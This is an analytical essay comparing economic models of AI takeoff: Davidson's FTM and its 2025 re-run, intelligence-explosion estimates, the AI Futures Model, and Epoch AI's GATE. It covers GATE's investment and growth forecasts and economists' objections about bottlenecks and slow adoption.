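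Davidson calls his treatment of investment "hacky". Spending in the FTM follows preset growth rates, one before wake-up and one after, regardless of whether another training run would be profitable. GATE replaces these rates with a planner's choices. According to the same essay, though, Davidson and Cotra came close in their forecasts of companies' willingness to spend and the price of computing power.

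Compute for experiments may limit software research more than labour does. If a lab has a thousand times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers will be waiting for results. The FTM includes this limit, but its strength is uncertain. The reviewer suggested the limit might be weak for some kinds of work, because researchers can often predict how a new design will perform at full scale from tests that use a tiny fraction of the compute.

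The reviewer thought takeoff would quite likely be much faster and sooner than Davidson's median, because of tricks the FTM can't capture. But if a model of this kind turned out to be right, they expected takeoff to be slower than his median, because he had probably underestimated the gap. They also complained that nobody had checked the model against data, and suggested starting it in 2012 to see how well it predicted the following decade.

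### The 2025 re-run

In 2025 John Crox partially checked the forecast by putting newer data from Epoch AI into the FTM, and published the results on the forum LessWrong. Effective compute in the largest training runs had been growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original interactive model. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* counts slightly differently, giving 10.7-fold a year against an expected 3.6-fold, and attributes most of the error to algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI estimates that they became three times as efficient each year.

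The low figure comes from Cotra. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months. She assumed progress towards much more general AI would be slower, and wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main component. Davidson adopted a doubling time of 2.5 years, called it conservative, and warned that a faster rate would bring full automation forward by two to five years.

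Crox also lowered T. He guessed that the best systems of late 2024, which he put at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's numbers imply about six orders of magnitude between 1% and full automation, so Crox placed T at about 2 × 10^32, nearly four orders below Davidson's best guess.

The interactive model's central scenario predicted full automation in 2040. The faster growth rates alone moved this date to 2034, the lower T alone to 2032, and both together to late 2028. Crox then allowed for a slowdown as training runs became too expensive and estimated about 2030, with a range from 2026 in his aggressive scenario to 2035 in his conservative one.

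By a rough calculation, little of this depends on AI speeding up its own development. Effective compute growing 12-fold a year gains 1.08 OOMs a year. Without any acceleration, it would rise from 10^27 in late 2024 to 2 × 10^32 about five years later, and to Davidson's original 10^36 by about 2033. The growth rates are measurements, though algorithmic efficiency is hard to measure. The new T is much less well supported, because it depends on the guess of 2.5% and applies a figure for AI research to the whole economy, even though the FTM treats AI research as easier to automate than other work. Crox acknowledged that a true share of 0.25% or 15% would change the forecast substantially.

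### The milestone for the end of 2026

In Crox's central scenario, AI can automate at least 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026 (now close), half by the end of 2027 and all of them by the end of 2028.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that AI's help with its own development had barely begun to have an effect by February 2026. That was ten months before Crox's date, and even 20% automation could have a small effect. By the formula for output gains, automating a fifth of research tasks raises research input by at least 25%. With a parallel penalty of 0.7, a 25% increase speeds up research by about 17%, which would be easy to miss.

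AI may already do a fifth of the small steps in AI research, since writing code is a large part of the job. AI is less likely to pass Davidson's stricter "readily automate" test, because it hasn't replaced the people who do a task if someone still has to direct or correct the code.

### From the whole economy to AI research

Davidson has since focused on the part of the FTM that produces its fastest growth. In 2025 he and Daniel Eth examined whether automating AI research would cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster. The key quantity is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, which is 1.25 in the FTM.

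If AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of research done per month. But the next doubling of efficiency requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If r is above 1, progress accelerates until something else stops it, and if r is below 1, progress slows down. For example, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before if r is 1.25, and 19% more if r is 0.8. Historical data put r close enough to 1 that it is uncertain whether progress would accelerate, and a shortage of compute for experiments could lower r.

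This approach does not require an estimate of how many of the economy's tasks AI can do, and it does not model a wake-up or GDP. It is less useful for studying the years of partial automation, which were the reason for using a task continuum.

The AI Futures Model keeps more of Davidson's method. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, elifland, bhalstead and colleagues (2025) forecast when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far surpass the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They also use a schedule that links effective compute to the share of tasks automated, and a CES function that combines AI and human work. But these tasks are all coding tasks, and a separate stage covers research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

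The AI Futures Model also sets the top of the schedule differently. Davidson took T from Cotra's estimates, which rely heavily on comparisons with the brain. The AI Futures Model starts from time horizons, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. It relates past growth in time horizons to growth in effective compute, extends the trend to the horizon that full automation of coding would require, and sets automation to 100% there. A second point on the schedule comes from an estimate of how much AI already speeds up coding. Both points use data from current AI systems, which is an improvement on comparisons with brains, but the required horizon is still a judgement. The developers would prefer to model how programmers delegate work to AI and review the results. They used a share of automated tasks because they hadn't finished an alternative in time.

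## GATE's forecasts of investment and growth

GATE replaces the FTM's preset spending rates with the choices of a planner who runs the world economy. Each year, the planner divides output among consumption, AI chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The planner also divides computing power between training AI and running it.

### The planner and the research budget

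The planner tries to make people's consumption over time as valuable as possible. Epoch AI writes this as maximising

∫ e^(−(β−g)t) · (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) dt

where c is consumption per person at time t, g is population growth and β is the discount rate. The default β is 5%, so benefits a year from now count for about 5% less than benefits today. The parameter η determines how quickly extra consumption loses value. At the default of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth about 37% as much to someone who already consumes twice as much. This gives the planner a reason not to invest too heavily, because people will be much richer once AI does most of the work. By default, the planner also knows exactly how much computation full automation will take.

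Research works differently from the FTM, where AI speeds it up by taking over researchers' tasks. In GATE, research depends on money. If S is software efficiency and I is annual spending on software research, then

growth rate of S = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ

In GATE's starting year, $5 billion of software research raises software efficiency by 70%. The default λ is only 0.14, so spending a hundred times as much would not quite double that rate. Once software is ten times as efficient, the same budget produces about half the growth rate. Hardware efficiency follows the same equation with different constants. AI helps research only by making the world richer, which gives the planner more to spend.

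GATE includes no other productivity growth, so better medicines, materials or management methods never raise output in the model, although AI might help to develop them. Epoch AI says this omission could make its growth estimates too low. It left such progress out partly because consumption could then grow without bound, which would be hard to handle in the planner's calculation.

### From automated tasks to output

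GATE combines labour, capital and natural resources in a Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A · E^(1−α−μ) · K^α · F^μ

Y is world output, A is the fixed level of technology, K is ordinary capital, and F is any input whose supply is fixed, such as land. E is the total labour input, which combines the amounts of all tasks through the CES function from Aghion and colleagues, with ρ at −0.65. On a task that AI can do, a digital worker is a perfect substitute for a person. By default, α is 0.35 and μ is zero, so F has no effect on output and labour's exponent is 0.65.

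Suppose AI can do a share x of tasks, AI labour is unlimited and the capital stock stays fixed. If displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output can rise by at most a factor of

1/(1−x)^1.65

With half of tasks automated, output can reach at most about 3.1 times that of an economy with no automation. If workers can't move, the exponent falls to 1 and the limit is 2 times.

At 30% automation, the ceiling is about 1.8. GATE starts with 10% of tasks automated, so part of that gain has already happened, and going from 10% to 30% can multiply output by only about 1.5. An economy growing 20% a year would reach that limit in a little over two years. Fast growth in GATE therefore requires automation to keep advancing, which raises the ceiling, and more capital also helps.

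For example, if AI goes from performing 30% of tasks to 38% in a year, the ceiling on output rises by 22%. The same eight-point increase raises the ceiling by 33% if AI starts at 50%, and by 67% if it starts at 70%, because it removes a larger fraction of the work that still limits output. Under GATE's automation function, an eight-point increase requires effective compute to grow by about half an order of magnitude. By Crox's figures, effective training compute has recently grown by about twice that much per year.

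### What the simulations show

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports GATE's forecasts under its default settings. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30%, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, requires AI that can do about 50% to 70% of tasks. World output grows by 23% in 2027, and the planner's optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output.

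Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, explain the investment figure by how much full automation would be worth. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and much of that would go to AI after full automation. Reaching that point sooner can therefore justify enormous spending years in advance.

The growth figure for 2027 results largely from the investment figure. At GATE's default price for computing power, $25 trillion would buy chips that perform 2.5 × 10^31 FLOP a year. With as much extra running time as GATE allows, automation starts to advance once the largest training run reaches about 10^28 effective FLOP, roughly 250 times the largest run at the start of 2025. GATE makes it very expensive to expand chip production quickly, but even if 90% of the money were wasted, the planner could reach that threshold in a year with 1% of the remaining chips.

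Potlogea and Ho call the 2027 figure "extremely unlikely". GATE's documentation, also by Epoch AI, describes the model's outputs as conditional forecasts, which show what follows from a set of assumptions, rather than Epoch AI's own forecasts. It warns that the software sometimes fails to find the planner's best choices, and suggests changing the parameters slightly to see whether a strange result persists.

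Epoch AI built three optional add-ons to make the simulations less aggressive:

- **Research wedge.** Companies don't capture all the benefits of their research, so they do too little of it. At a setting of 10, the planner believes that research spending is only a tenth as effective as it really is, and never learns otherwise.
- **Investor uncertainty.** The planner gives a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks, and finds out only when AI passes that point.
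- **No labour reallocation.** People whose tasks AI takes over do no other work.

With all three add-ons switched on, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak, and it still exceeds 30% around full automation. This is decent evidence that the result doesn't depend on a perfectly informed planner. However, none of the add-ons changes ρ or adds a delay between AI becoming able to do a task and businesses using it, and most of the economists' objections concern one or the other.

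### Investment and growth in 2025 and 2026

GATE's starting values for 2024 are world output of $110 trillion and spending on computing power of about $200 billion. The planner spends $25 trillion in 2025, 125 times as much as in 2024. Actual investment also rose quickly, but the planner's 2025 figure is about 60 times the roughly $400 billion of capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together reported for that year. Not all of that $400 billion was for AI. Early in 2026, the four companies forecast capital spending of about $650 billion for the year.

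World output grew by a little over 3% in 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund, which in January 2026 expected about the same for 2026. Growth would have to rise about sevenfold in 2027 to match GATE's default simulation.

When Epoch AI launched GATE in March 2025, it acknowledged that the model's immediate investment of nearly $20 trillion a year in AI was unrealistic. Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main cause. The research wedge barely changes investment in 2025, and adding investor uncertainty lowers it only to about 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may also fear regulation or heavy taxes, or doubt that robots will be cheap enough to automate physical work.

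They also treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That seems to give the model too much credit, because an investor in 2025 did not know T, and GATE's own range for it is 10^33 to 10^41 effective FLOP. The uncertainty add-on varies how far automation can go, but not how much computation it requires.

Because actual investment fell short of GATE's forecast, the growth forecast is also hard to test. If the world economy grows by 3% in 2027, that would be little evidence about GATE's production function, because the chips that the simulated economy uses were not built. A better test would set investment in GATE to its actual path and compare the resulting growth with actual growth. Epoch AI suggests a similar exercise for researchers, in which they fit the parameters to current spending on computing power.

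### How much bottlenecks matter

Potlogea and Ho conclude that economists overrate bottleneck effects. People can't quickly make more workers, but they can make more chips, so AI lets the economy accumulate labour as it does capital. They report that even much stronger bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu had already made the related argument that the economy can grow explosively for a while before it reaches a ceiling, even if regulation or a preference for human work keeps AI from doing some tasks. They still thought explosive growth this century was only about as likely as not, given AI that can do nearly everything.

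Charles Jones, who co-wrote the CES version of Zeira's model, expects bottlenecks to matter much more. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that growth will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of "weak links", which delays the large gains. He points to the history of computing, in which a desktop computer came to have about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year (summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

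Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, whereas GATE's ρ implies about 0.6. One of their reasons is that computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew rapidly. They also point out that most studies estimate the elasticity between capital and labour, which is higher than the elasticity between tasks because firms can respond to a change in prices by automating more tasks. GATE's default comes from estimates for the aggregate economy, which is a good reason to think it makes bottlenecks too weak.

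The table puts both elasticities into GATE's production function, again with unlimited AI labour and fixed capital.

| Share of tasks AI can do | GATE's default, workers move | GATE's default, workers can't move | Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, workers move | Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, workers can't move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
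| 70% | 7.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

Whether displaced workers can move to other tasks matters about as much as the elasticity. In Jones and Tonetti's most striking example, AI does an infinite amount of all cognitive work, which is worth a third of GDP, and output rises by only 18%. They hold the rest of the economy fixed, so the half of the workforce that AI displaces does nothing else. If those people could take up the remaining human tasks, the same formula would give a gain of nearly 50%.

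But the elasticity can't explain most of the gap between 2% and 20% growth. Even with Jones and Tonetti's value, raising the automated share of tasks from 30% to 38% in a year lifts GATE's ceiling by 12%. The speed of automation makes a bigger difference. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in the American private business sector in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They got these shares by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research, which they call a "heroic measurement", and they clearly count far more as automation than GATE does with its 10%. On these figures, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with 11% when the automated share goes from 30% to 38% in a year. At the historical pace, GATE's production function would give growth of just under 3% a year, even with its weaker bottlenecks.

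Jones and Tonetti's own simulations show the same sensitivity. If automation by AI follows past patterns, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In updated simulations that Jones presented in May 2026, growth in the fast case reaches 13%. So Jones doesn't rule out explosive growth either, and much of the disagreement with Epoch AI is about when it could happen. *Bridging Distant Ideas*, an April 2026 paper on AI and research, describes another model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

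Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the pace will be much faster than Jones expects. It forecasts robots that can do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. After that, the elasticity between human tasks would hardly matter, because the remaining bottlenecks would be things like energy. This argument depends on AI's rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks carrying over to physical work, which GATE effectively assumes too.

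A separate objection is that adoption would be slow. Discussing GATE on Empiricrafting's podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. World output can't grow that fast unless output rises in nearly every sector, including mining by hand and cleaning, and they saw no way to reorganise so much work in two years. They also objected to using one elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, which requires judging how well trimming a hedge substitutes for driving a bus. Some automation also adds little to output. For example, software now transcribes their podcast, but without it they probably wouldn't have a transcript.

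Potlogea and Ho accept that GATE leaves out slow adoption and the robots needed for manual work. In forecasts for the next few years, these omissions seem more serious than the choice of ρ.

### Objections from the other side

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks GATE is far too conservative. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, a review based on about three hours with the paper, he says GATE improves on earlier models in how it represents AI generating revenue and that revenue funding chip factories. But he thinks its assumptions about the most important questions are "fatal" and "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance". AI that thinks faster or better than people could speed up software research or find much quicker ways to build chip factories. When he ran GATE's 95th-percentile scenario, the takeoff was much less aggressive than his median forecast.

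GATE's equations support the objection. Full automation in the model means only that AI can do everything people already do. The research equation can't represent a million AI researchers who are better than the best people. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE can't produce a "software intelligence explosion" as usually described, in which AI improves itself rapidly without much economic growth. The model could produce such fast software progress only if the whole economy grew by about 1,000% a year.

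The economist Ben Golub was more positive. In a review for Epoch AI, he called GATE "an impressive achievement" and particularly liked its distinction between better chips, which improve only newly installed hardware, and better software, which improves existing hardware too. His main criticism was that ρ never changes. AI that does routine work makes experienced professionals more valuable, but later AI might supervise or replace them, so people and AI could go from complements to substitutes. Golub thought a changing ρ might overturn many of the model's qualitative results. The GATE paper lists the fixed ρ among its limitations and cites the work by Ide and Talamàs that Golub recommended.

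Golub also questioned the idea behind the research wedge, that companies do too little AI research. AI could cause serious harm, including through weapons, that developers don't pay for, so slower development might be better for society. GATE's planner counts only consumption, and Potlogea and Ho concede that any case for more investment has to be weighed against such harms.

They generally reply to critics that objections come from both directions, which they take as a reason for moderate confidence. They find it hard to justify near-certainty that explosive growth will happen, or that it won't. But GATE could forecast too much growth early on and too little later. Benzell and Fradkin mostly object to its forecasts for the next few years, when adoption takes time and most physical work still needs people. Greenblatt's objection matters most later, when AI can do most research. If all three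 are right, growth would start later than in GATE and then accelerate more sharply.

In March 2025, Epoch AI promised a follow-up technical paper that would examine GATE's predictions in more detail. Potlogea and Ho published a post that June, but it is a short discussion of the main results, and GATE's documentation refers readers only to the original paper and the launch post.
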